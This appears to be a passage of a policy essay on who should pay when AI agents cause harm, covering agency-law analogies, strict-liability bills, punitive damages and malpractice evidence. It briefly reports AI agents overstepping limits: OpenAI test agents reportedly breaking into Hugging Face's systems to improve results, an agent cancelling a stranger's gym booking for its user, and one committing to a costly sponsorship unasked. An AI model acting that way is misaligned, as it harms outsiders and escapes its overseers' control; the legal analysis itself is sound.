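Google was both developer and deployer, so the Munich court didn't have to choose between the two roles. In the booking case, a court would have to choose among Anthropic, OpenClaw's makers and Andrew. An argument based on control over the algorithms would point to Anthropic and OpenClaw's makers. But the Munich case concerned a false statement, so a court would need another legal basis to attribute a cancelled reservation to them.

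### Who would be the employer?

Anat Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes applying the employer's liability to AI systems by analogy. The human or company behind a system would pay for the harm it does, however careful they had been, so victims would no longer need to show that the system was defective or an engineer careless. Lior prefers this analogy to others scholars have suggested, which compare AI systems to products, animals or electronic persons.

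The employee analogy works well for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and gave them their task, so it is the only possible employer. The agents reportedly broke into Hugging Face's computers to get better test results for OpenAI. An employee who did the same for an employer might well be acting within the scope of employment, even if the employer never wanted the break-in.

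In the booking case, more than one party could be treated as the employer. Andrew chose the goal and stood to benefit from it, as an employer would, but he had no part in training the agent and little idea of how it would behave. Anthropic and OpenClaw's makers shaped its behaviour but didn't know that Andrew wanted a gym class.

Courts face a similar question when a staffing agency lends a worker to another business, and they often ask which of the two had the right to control the work at the time. That test doesn't give a clear answer for AI agents, because the user controls the agent's goal and permissions while the developer controls much of its conduct.

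Who counts as the employer matters a great deal for design. If it is Andrew, users have a reason to give agents less access, whereas if it is Anthropic, the rule comes close to strict liability for developers. Lior's analogy explains why somebody should pay without proof of carelessness, but it doesn't determine who that should be.

### Can anyone manage an AI agent like an employee?

An employer that pays for its staff's mistakes can reward careful work, supervise more closely and dismiss people who cause harm. Kolt doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents, because agents act at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

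His example is a user who asks an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents. A human employee could fill many of these gaps by thinking about what might get them fired.

An AI agent has no salary or career to lose. The developer can reward good conduct in training, but that happens long before the user hands over a task. Monitoring is also difficult, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed. A court can't fine software, and shutting down one copy leaves the others running. But retraining a model can correct all its future copies at once, which is an advantage developers have over employers.

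Kolt's analysis suggests that making Andrew pay as principal would do little to change how his agent behaves. He could restrict its access or choose another product, but he couldn't improve its judgement. Agency theory also mostly concerns protecting principals from disloyal agents. Andrew's agent harmed a stranger by serving Andrew too eagerly, and a more loyal agent might have done the same.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026). They argue that software engineering already constrains AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines people. Agents often reach other companies' computers through an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that the other computer will accept. Some people worry that an agent might order a thousand pizzas by mistake, but if the restaurant's API accepts at most ten per order, the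 agent can't get around the limit by persuasion, as a person might with a new member of staff.

They would also use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They think current alignment methods neglect the duty of loyalty, which developers could train agents to observe. Agents could also explain themselves so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes.

Relying on APIs to limit agents works only if somebody has built the limits correctly, and in the booking case the gym's system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. This approach also leaves much of the work to the businesses that agents visit, which are often among the victims. Desai and Riedl are probably right that a good technical barrier prevents more harm than a threat to sue the user. But their approach doesn't identify a principal who must pay when the barrier fails, so it gives the stranger no claim and nobody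 a new financial reason to build the barrier.

### Sorting cases by who planned the harmful step

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts examine the agent's log and ask how the user and the agent arrived at the harmful step. There are four possibilities:

- **The user directs every step.** The AI is a tool, and ordinary product liability applies.
- **The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means.** The user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, and usually isn't liable for means they neither controlled nor approved. Responsibility may fall on the developer or deployer that failed to limit the agent.
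- **The AI gives advice and a person carries it out.** A professional has to check the advice, but the developer may be liable if it hid how uncertain the advice was.
- **The agent pursues a new goal that nobody gave it.** This is the software equivalent of a frolic. The user isn't liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

Yao applies the second category to a case that the New York Times reported. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He couldn't pay that, but eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so the agent wasn't on a frolic. But a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a payment of that size, so the companies behind the agent may be liable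 if they set no spending cap and required no confirmation.

The booking case belongs in the same category, because removing the person in first place was a direct means to Andrew's goal. Andrew would be like a contractor's customer, and that person's claim would be against Anthropic or OpenClaw's makers for letting the agent affect an outsider without confirmation. Andrew might share the blame if he knowingly gave the agent very broad authority.

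The framework gives courts practical questions to ask, but it relies on a transfer of liability that agency law doesn't provide for. When a human contractor causes harm, the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao transfers the liability to the company that built or deployed it. Without a legal rule for that transfer, the victim still has to prove carelessness or a defect.

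The control test could also reward users for giving vague instructions, because a user who specifies less about the means has less control. Yao's rule about users who knowingly grant broad authority only partly fixes this. Whether an agent chose a bad means or pursued a new goal may also depend on the subgoals it wrote in the log, which may not accurately describe what produced its behaviour.

Yao's proposed standard of care would require confirmation before high-risk steps, clear signs of uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and tamper-evident logs. If logs are missing, a court could draw conclusions against the company that controlled them. Developers would then gain much less under negligence law from keeping sparse records.

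### Companies that AI agents run

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes creating a legal person that victims could sue. This "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AI systems run, and it could hold property and make contracts.

The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AI systems. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the certificate. Victims could then trace the action to a company and its owners, even if dozens of short-lived agents had worked on the task. The owners could also be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

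Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make AI systems respond to damages. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so those that manage an A-corp would avoid causing harm that might deprive it of these resources. Badly managed A-corps would eventually run out of money and disappear. This would answer part of Kolt's objection about incentives, and it doesn't require AI systems to be conscious.

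Traceability is a more convincing benefit than the financial incentive to avoid harm. An agent that exists for a single short task may have no goal that depends on the company's future wealth, and a company that victims rarely sue can stay rich while doing harm. But traceability depends on websites demanding a certificate, and an agent that exploits a security flaw may not need to show one.

If the gym had accepted only certified requests, the principal in the booking case would be easy to identify. It would be the A-corp, and behind it the owner, who might be Andrew. But if the A-corp held only $100, a successful claim might be worth little. Roman law had a similar limit, according to Mukherjee and Chang. Slaves could trade with a fund that their master let them manage, and creditors could recover only up to the fund's value unless the master had ordered the transaction.

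A-corps would also need new legislation. Delaware, for example, requires a company's directors to be human beings.

### What liable customers would ask developers to build

If the principal is the user or the deployer, that party has a reason to control what the agent can access. A business would want permissions for each task, spending limits, and logs of what its staff asked for and what the agent did. The business could use the logs to blame the developer, but they could also show that it gave the agent too much access.

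This pressure affects the developer only through sales. In the earlier example with three designs, confirming irreversible steps costs 50 cents a task and prevents $1.40 of harm. A deployer that had to pay for all the harm would pay extra for the confirmations, and the developer could profit by offering them.

If victims claimed for only one harm in ten, the deployer would save just 14 cents a task and wouldn't buy the safer design. Demand for that design would also be weak if deployers couldn't tell which agent was safer, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model, or if a contract moved the loss to someone else.

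Large companies can test products and negotiate for better controls, but individual users mostly can't. Someone who gives the least careful agent 500 tasks a year has roughly a 5% annual chance of causing a $20,000 harm. Many users wouldn't know the risk, and some couldn't pay for the harm. But users would notice every confirmation prompt, so a developer competing for their business might gain more by removing prompts than by adding them.

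Customers also can't demand safeguards for agents that a developer uses only internally. If courts applied the employer's rule to those agents, as they might for OpenAI's tests, the company that can retrain the model would pay the damages directly.

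## Should developers pay even when they took care?

Most people harmed by an AI agent would have to prove that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. American courts require neither for a few activities, such as blasting, that they call abnormally dangerous. Anyone who carries out such an activity must pay for the resulting harm, no matter how careful they were.

In *Spano v. Perini* (1969), contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage and wrecked it. The owner didn't accuse them of carelessness, and New York's highest court ruled that he didn't need to prove it. Blasting was lawful, but the court still had to decide whether the blasters or an innocent neighbour should pay for the damage.

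Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that strict liability for AI would shift risk from society to the companies seeking vast revenues.

### Is an AI agent like dynamite?

Courts have traditionally weighed six factors, which come from the Restatement (Second) of Torts.

| Factor | Blasting in a city | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is harm? | Likely | Unlikely for most tasks |
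| How bad could it be? | Deaths and wrecked buildings | Usually minor, possibly catastrophic |
| Can reasonable care remove the risk? | No | Partly |
| Is the activity common? | No | Using agents is, but training advanced models isn't |
| Does it suit the place? | Often not | Hard to apply to software |
| Is its value worth the danger? | Often | Courts may well think so |

Ryan Calo predicts that courts won't impose strict liability on AI they see as useful, which fits the last factor. But usefulness can't be decisive, because courts hold blasters strictly liable even when they are digging useful tunnels. The newer Restatement (Third) leaves usefulness out of its test, which requires that the activity be uncommon and carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

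Calo is probably right anyway, because agents fit the newer test poorly too. Most of them threaten money, bookings and data, not people's bodies. Reasonable care can also prevent many of the harms. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railway tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and a federal appeals court applied negligence because careful handling could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could similarly have removed the outside link that its agents used to reach Hugging Face.

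The Restatement (Third) treats electricity supply as a common activity even where one company provides it, because the wires reach most homes. A court could reason the same way about a model that millions of people use, even though only a few companies train the most advanced models. Blasting is a better comparison for testing a model's hacking skills with its guardrails off, which few companies do and which can go badly wrong.

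Calo also told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, went further and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, Roll Call reports. Legislators can impose strict liability without waiting for courts to weigh the factors, and two proposals from 2026 would do so.

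### A bill for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that any American state could adopt. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its bill would declare the development, training and release of frontier models, the most advanced ones, abnormally dangerous. A developer would then be strictly liable if its model caused any of the following:

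- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1bn of property damage within twelve months

The bill covers only developers that have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though each state could change that figure. The model must also be general-purpose and capable of causing harm on that scale. Because the bill covers development as well as release, it would apply to a model that escaped during a test, a case product liability mostly doesn't cover. The Hugging Face breach would probably fall below the thresholds.

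Deaths and injuries count toward the bill's threshold whether they come from one event or add up over twelve months. Suppose 200 million people use a health assistant and its mistakes kill one in a million of them each year, or 200 people. The developer would be strictly liable for those deaths even if the assistant saved thousands of other lives. A less popular assistant with the same error rate could stay under the threshold. The bill covers some ordinary harm from very popular products as well as sudden disasters.

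An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For five years after release, its developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, or of a model that others derive from it. The general rule has no time limit and doesn't mention foreseeability. The bill doesn't make clear whether the open-weight clause narrows the general rule or adds to it, so it's uncertain whether the developer would still be strictly liable after the five years end.

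The bill would also stop developers from shifting this liability by contract. Terms of service couldn't cap it or force victims into arbitration, and a term that made another company cover the developer's liability would be void. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) justifies this on the grounds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies with little ability to test or fix the model. Developers could still pass some of the cost on to customers by raising prices.

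Read literally, the ban covers ordinary liability insurance, because it voids any term that requires somebody "other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify one. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a state that adopted the text should add an exception for insurers.

Deployers, cloud hosts, users and universities would be exempt from the new liability, but existing law would still apply to them. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, a victim could claim the full amount from any of them, and the developers would split the cost among themselves.

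The Future of Life Institute also argues that victims can't prove carelessness or a defect when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Anat Lior, who proposed the employee analogy, thinks courts can often manage without that evidence. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Her point is weaker for misuse, such as when somebody uses a model to help build a bioweapon, because the model may not obviously malfunction. Even under strict liability, victims of such misuse would still have to show that the model's help caused the attack.

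### A bill for everyday agents

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, liability instead depends on whether a developer's safeguards were unreasonable.

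| | Future of Life Institute bill | CLAIM Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where it would apply | States that adopt it | The whole United States |
| Who would pay | Frontier developers | AI developers |
| For what | Catastrophic harm | Harm that agents do to third parties |
| Is reasonable care a defence? | No | No |
| Stage | Model text, July 2026 | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

The CLAIM Act could affect everyday design much more, because even a careful developer would pay for the remaining harm, such as the 30 harms a year from the middle design in the earlier example.

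Even so, the stranger in the booking case might get no compensation, because a lost place in a gym class may not count as harm. The final definition of harm would therefore matter about as much as the standard of care. Congress would also have to say whether "developer" means Anthropic, the makers of OpenClaw or both.

### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

The Future of Life Institute's bill makes the developer pay after a catastrophe, when the developer may have no money left. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes collecting some of the money earlier. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due out in the Oregon Law Review in 2027, he argues for strict liability combined with punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim's own loss.

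Courts normally award punitive damages to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them without either when a smaller accident shows that the developer took a risk of an uninsurable disaster. The extra charge is

chance that such an accident becomes a disaster × loss that nobody could collect

Suppose an agent that controls pumps for a water company causes a $1m accident. Investigators find that one in 1,000 accidents of this kind would become a $10bn disaster, and that the developer could pay none of that. The extra charge is then $10bn ÷ 1,000 = $10m, so the developer pays $11m in total.

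Suppose the agent has one such accident a year on average, and a $2m safeguard would halve the rate of both accidents and disasters. Under ordinary strict liability, the safeguard would save the developer only $0.5m in damages, so the developer wouldn't buy it. With Weil's charge, the safeguard would save the developer $5.5m, which equals the average harm it prevents, so the developer would buy it.

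The probability has to be the number of disasters per smaller accident, not the chance that the product ever causes a disaster. If a product had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing the disaster but only a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first, a court that charged $10m for the accident would collect $1m on average, so it would have to charge $100m to cover the whole risk.

The charge can also encourage the wrong safeguard. A $2m fix might prevent 90% of the small accidents and none of the disasters. If courts kept the charge at $10m, the fix would save the developer $9.9m in liability, though it would prevent only $0.9m of harm. To correct this, courts would have to notice that one accident in 100 now becomes a disaster and raise the charge to $100m. Weil's proposal therefore works best where the same precautions prevent both small accidents and disasters.

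American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be acceptable, and $10m on top of $1m is ten times. The court also ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all of the disaster's potential victims would be outside it. Congress could perhaps let the government collect the charge as a civil penalty, which would also avoid giving one victim ten times their loss on top of compensation.

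### The administration's preference for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (as reported by Stanciuc). He was defending existing law, which mostly requires fault, although his statement taken literally sounds like strict liability. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland.

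In a policy framework in March, the White House proposed that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and that Congress should avoid open-ended liability rules that could lead to excessive lawsuits, according to a summary in The Fulcrum. The framework would exclude the misuse cases in the Future of Life Institute's bill, including its bioweapon example. In September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding", but an injured stranger can't sue a company for breaking a moral commitment.

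The administration's best argument is that courts can adapt old rules without Congress having to predict how agents will fail. Ohm also praised this flexibility in his testimony. But waiting may not close the gaps in existing law. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, while current law might hold nobody responsible. In those cases, the administration can't rely on the threat of damages unless courts or Congress first create a claim.

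### Would strict liability stop useful AI?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, warned in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2025 that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to a halt. He noted that many innovative American industries, including rocket launches and mobile phone towers, have some protection from lawsuits. These examples show that protection and innovation occurred together, but not how much innovation would have been lost without the protection.

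Ball would prefer to settle most liability by contract, perhaps through terms that AI systems negotiate for each use. In return, AI companies would be shielded from tort claims. Contracts suit a dispute between a developer and a business customer, but a reader of the newsletter pointed out that an injured bystander has no contract with anyone. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but without tort law the two sides would have little reason to offer much.

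Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for all misuse. In one of his examples, a model teaches a beginner to code so well that the beginner can break into a crypto wallet. In another, a model makes sending email so efficient that a criminal spreads malware to more computers. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay in both cases, just for releasing something useful. He thinks virtually all courts would reject that result.

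This is a good reason to limit strict liability, but a weaker reason to reject it. The Future of Life Institute's high thresholds exclude both of his examples. Trahan's bill might exclude them too if Congress limited it to harm from an agent's own actions and left out crimes that people commit with an agent's help.

### China and open models

At the Senate hearing where Ohm testified, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed that the United States must not fall behind China. Higher legal costs could slow American developers, at least on low-profit products. The Future of Life Institute's bill would formally cover foreign developers too, because it applies whenever the victim lives in the state or the model is available there. But a judgment against a Chinese company with no American assets may be impossible to collect, so the senators' concern has some merit, particularly for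 models that anyone can download.

Open-weight developers would face the hardest choice because they can't recall downloaded copies after an accident, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it or shut it down. Ramakrishnan lists possible harms from fewer open releases: independent safety researchers would lose access to models' inner workings, a few large companies would gain market power, and foreign governments' models might spread in place of American ones. But open release can also give those governments better military and intelligence tools.

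Suppose an open model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a foreseeable $10bn disaster. If the developer could pay for the disaster in full, its expected liability over five years would be about $5m. A large company might accept that for a model that helps its other business. A developer that earns little from the release might keep the model closed, even if releasing it would do a lot of good for others.

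One possible compromise is for a developer to release a powerful model first to the operators of important computer systems, so that they can fix weaknesses before it is released more widely. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted access to powerful recent models. Strict liability would give developers a reason to release models gradually if doing so reduced the risk enough to justify the delay.

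### Courts that guess, and disasters that nobody survives to sue over

Nobody has reliable figures for how often an agent's small accident would become a disaster. If a court estimated the chance in the water example at one in 10,000, Weil's charge would be $1m, and the developer would again leave out the $2m safeguard. If the court estimated it at one in 100, the charge would be $100m, and only an extremely profitable agent would be worth releasing.

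Weil's supporters can reply that awarding only ordinary damages also involves a guess, because it sets the charge for the uncollectable loss at zero. Errors in both directions matter less if they average out across many cases, but they may not, since jurors who have just heard about an accident could easily exaggerate how close it came to disaster. Developers' own risk estimates would help courts, but a company that expected those estimates to increase the damages it owed might stop writing them down.

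Other disasters may come without a smaller accident first. Weil's charge can't deter those, and the threat of a lawsuit does little if the loss is far greater than the developer's assets or if the courts no longer function. Weil's wider plan includes compulsory insurance, which would at least make more money available for damages. Ball thinks managers also tend to disregard extreme costs instead of investing to prevent them. Liability therefore can't replace direct safety rules for disasters that come without warning, though it can still help with the others.

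### What would change in the agents

Strict liability makes some defensive design pointless. An approval prompt that records Andrew's consent might help a developer show that it took care, but a strictly liable developer would owe the stranger just as much. The prompt would save that developer money only if it prevented harm.

A developer could, however, try to avoid the rule. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, it might keep a training run just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A parent company might also put a risky model in a subsidiary with few assets and leave its daily management to others, because the bill excludes passive investors. Under any of the proposals, a developer could settle small accidents quietly to keep them out of court. Weil's charge would strengthen the incentive to settle, since it would turn a $1m claim into an $11m one.

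For the agents that remain on the market, the institute's bill would mostly affect access to critical systems, refusals of dangerous requests and the security of the model's weights, while Trahan's would give developers a reason to adjust everyday permissions, confirmations and spending limits. Trahan's bill would also give developers a reason to raise prices to cover the remaining harm, so people would use agents for fewer low-value tasks.

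Some agents would never be released. Suppose the water agent would earn its developer $6m a year before safeguards and damages, and would bring other people $4m of benefits that the developer can't charge for. The table shows the results with and without the $2m safeguard.

| Choice | Developer's profit, ordinary strict liability | Developer's profit, with Weil's charge | Net benefit to society |
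|---|---|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | $5.0m | −$5.0m | −$1.0m |
| Release with the safeguard | $3.5m | −$1.5m | $2.5m |
| Don't release | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under ordinary strict liability, the developer releases the dangerous version. Weil's charge stops that release, but it also stops the developer from releasing the safer version with the safeguard, which would have been worth having. If the developer could earn $8m instead, perhaps because the people who benefit pay part of the cost, it would release the safer version.

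## Did lawsuits make doctors safer or only more cautious?

In theory, liability can lead to too little care, too much, or about the right amount. Medicine offers the most evidence on which of these happens in practice. Malpractice claims are negligence claims. American states have changed the laws that govern them many times since the 1970s, mostly to make claims harder to win or worth less money. Researchers can compare how doctors treated patients before and after each change, and can check the results against states that left their laws alone.

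### Defensive medicine

Kessler's *The Medical Liability System* defines defensive medicine as precautionary treatment with little medical benefit that doctors give out of fear of liability. For example, a doctor might order a scan mainly so that nobody can later accuse them of missing something. Some researchers call the opposite response "negative" defensive medicine, when doctors avoid risky operations that could lead to a lawsuit.

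Health insurance encourages the extra tests. In Kessler's example, a $500 test has a 1-in-100 chance of giving the patient another year of life, so each year gained costs $50,000. If the patient paid only $50 and an insurer paid the rest, the test would look worthwhile to anyone who valued a year of life at more than $5,000. The test also gives the doctor some protection in court at almost no personal expense. Most doctors have insurance that pays any damages, but it doesn't cover the time they lose to a lawsuit or the harm to their reputation.

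To measure how much care is defensive, researchers need data on patients' health as well as spending. If hospital bills fall by 5% after a state limits malpractice damages, doctors may have dropped useless tests or useful ones. Extra care is defensive only if it doesn't help patients, or helps them too little to justify its cost. The answer also depends on how researchers measure health, because a study that counts only deaths will miss injuries such as nerve damage.

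### Heart patients after tort reform

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans who received hospital treatment for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. They compared states that had passed "direct" reforms, such as caps on damages, with states that hadn't. Kessler's essay gives these figures for heart attacks, with spending in 1991 dollars:

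| States | Hospital spending per patient, 1984 | 1990 | Growth | Deaths within a year, 1984 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct reform | $10,194 | $12,618 | 23.8% | 40.2% | 35.7% |
| Direct reform in 1985–87 | $11,304 | $13,186 | 16.6% | 39.5% | 35.3% |

Spending grew more slowly in states that passed reforms than in states that didn't, while deaths fell by about the same amount in both. After adjusting for other differences, Kessler and McClellan concluded that direct reforms cut spending by 5% to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications. They also checked laws that only shortened the deadline for suing, which shouldn't affect the treatment of elderly heart patients, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that some other difference between the states explains the slower growth in spending.

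Kessler and McClellan estimated that the extra care in states with more legal pressure cost over $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year. At the low end of their statistical range, the figure is over $100,000. Some survivors would live for several years, so the study can't quite rule out that the care was worth its price. They also measured health by deaths and repeat heart attacks, which would miss most lesser injuries.

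### Soldiers who cannot sue

Reforms usually reduce the threat of lawsuits without ending them. The US military health system offers a rarer comparison, because active-duty patients can't sue for malpractice at all when military doctors treat them on a base. Their dependents can sue, and so can any patient treated at a civilian hospital.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses these rules to separate the effect of immunity from other differences between military and civilian hospitals. Suppose active-duty patients receive 8% less care on base than off, and dependents receive 3% less. The 3% probably reflects how the hospitals work, which leaves about 5% for immunity. The paper also studies closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

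*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), NBER's summary of a working paper by Frakes and Gruber, reports that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5% under both of the study's approaches. The study covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Diagnostic testing was 22% lower among patients who couldn't sue. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, though they describe their evidence as "suggestive".

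This is probably the best study of defensive medicine, since it includes patients with no right to sue. But active-duty patients are healthier than most, and an error that would kill a frail patient may do a soldier no lasting harm. Military doctors are also more likely to be salaried, so they may gain less from ordering tests. Many also treat dependents, who can sue, and habits formed with them may carry over to active-duty patients, who can't. The study could therefore understate the effect of immunity.

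### Births, where fear of a lawsuit can mean less treatment

In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) examined American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that limiting liability could increase treatment. In their model, a doctor weighs the benefits of a procedure, including the fee, against the chance of an error multiplied by what the error would cost the doctor.

Suppose a caesarean section (C-section) is worth $1,000 more to the doctor than waiting for a natural birth, but raises the chance of an error by one percentage point. If an error costs the doctor $150,000 in money, time and reputation, the added risk costs $1,500 and the doctor waits. A cap on damages that reduces the cost of an error to $80,000 lowers the cost of the added risk to $800, so the doctor operates. Fees for C-sections were roughly double those for natural births.

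Two types of reform had opposite effects:

| Reform | C-sections | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | Up about 5% | Up 6% |
| Limit on joint and several liability | Down about 7% | Down 13% |

Joint and several liability lets a patient collect the full damages from any one defendant, even one only slightly to blame. The reforms typically limited this to defendants with at least half the blame. Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors then took more care because their liability depended more on their own mistakes and less on a nurse's or the hospital's. Neither reform affected complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position, and this supports their explanation. Newborns' scores on a standard health check didn't change either.

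Currie and MacLeod's result for joint and several liability held up in most of their checks. Their result for caps is weaker, because states often passed the two reforms together and the estimates changed when they looked at caps separately. The link between caps and complications also became less certain when they left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas.

In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, Frakes and Gruber (2020) later found that military doctors immune from lawsuits also performed more C-sections, about 4% more according to MIT News. Gruber suggests that doctors who worry about errors of commission (harms caused by acting) may treat patients less. Fear of lawsuits can therefore lead doctors to order more tests, to avoid being accused of doing too little, and to perform fewer surgeries, to avoid being accused of doing too much.

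### Patient safety after damages caps

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps on damages for pain and suffering were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. They measured these injuries with patient safety indicators, which count events such as accidental cuts during surgery, wounds that reopen and blood clots after an operation. According to an early abstract reproduced by Public Citizen, they compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that didn't.

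*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review by Mello, Frakes and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, reports the results of a 2018 version. Caps raised the share of patients with any such event by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.6 more patients per 1,000. Outside childbirth, non-fatal injuries rose significantly in 62 of 93 statistical tests, but deaths rose significantly in only 4 of 18.

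Five states are a small sample, and something else may have changed in them at the same time. The mix of patients admitted may also have changed. Suppose a hospital admits 900 sick patients, 2% of whom suffer an injury, and 100 nearly healthy ones, none of whom do. Its injury rate is 1.8%. If a cap makes doctors comfortable sending the nearly healthy ones home, the rate rises to 2.0% even though nobody's care got worse. Admissions are unlikely to fall that much, but a smaller fall could explain part of the result.

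Even so, the study is the most direct evidence that malpractice law prevents some injuries. Mello and colleagues found no obvious weakness in it apart from its narrow focus on one type of reform. Its findings are also consistent with the heart study's, because accidental cuts and reopened wounds rarely affect death rates.

### The overall balance

Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies from 1990 to 2019 and sorted them by whether greater liability was associated with better care. Some studies appear in more than one row of the table.

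| Outcome | Studies | No evidence of better care | Some evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as injuries and screening | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Much of the evidence of a benefit is weak. One childbirth study found a significant benefit in 2 of 23 tests, but chance alone would likely produce about one. The review concludes that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care.

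That conclusion is about the difference between more liability and less. Only the military research covered patients who had no right to sue, so we can't infer from the review how doctors would behave if malpractice law disappeared.

In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial in the same issue, Sage and Underhill (2020) find the review convincing but give two reasons the studies may have missed an effect. First, many doctors don't know their state's malpractice law, so a subtle change may not affect them. Second, 21 of the 37 studies measured legal pressure partly by the number or cost of claims, or by insurance premiums. Careless doctors attract more claims, which can make liability look harmful or useless even if it prevents some injuries.

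In the newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) examine more than 100 pieces of evidence. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce overall health spending and some kinds of treatment without making patients worse off. The evidence on diagnostic tests is mixed, which is surprising because tests are the best-known form of defensive medicine. For procedures during childbirth, they count ten findings of a reduction, ten of an increase and thirty of no clear effect.

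"No clear change" would be a safer summary than "no harm". Outside childbirth, some of the stronger studies found that caps had no effect on patients and a few found improvements, but two found more injuries or deaths from complications. Many of the null results could also be too imprecise to rule out a modest harm. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members face malpractice claims, funded the review, though the review's authors say the views are their own.

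### How anaesthesia became safer

People often cite anaesthesia as the success story of malpractice law. In the 1970s and early 1980s, anaesthetists paid high insurance premiums because their mistakes could kill or brain-damage healthy patients. From the mid-1980s, the American Society of Anesthesiologists collected insurers' files on closed claims, including those that ended without payment, and anaesthetists read them and recorded what had gone wrong. This Closed Claims Project found that many of the worst injuries came from patients not getting enough oxygen, which better monitoring could often have caught in time.

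A single hospital might see such an injury once in several years, so its staff couldn't easily spot a pattern, but the insurers had files from many hospitals. In this case, lawsuits helped by producing information, whether or not they frightened anyone into being careful.

Some evidence links insurance costs to new standards. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* reports that high premiums led people from Harvard's hospitals to discuss the guidelines they drew up in 1983. Insurers generally set premiums by specialty and area, so an anaesthetist could do little to lower their own premium by being careful, but the whole specialty could hope to lower everyone's by reducing injuries. This may be why anaesthetists acted as a group.

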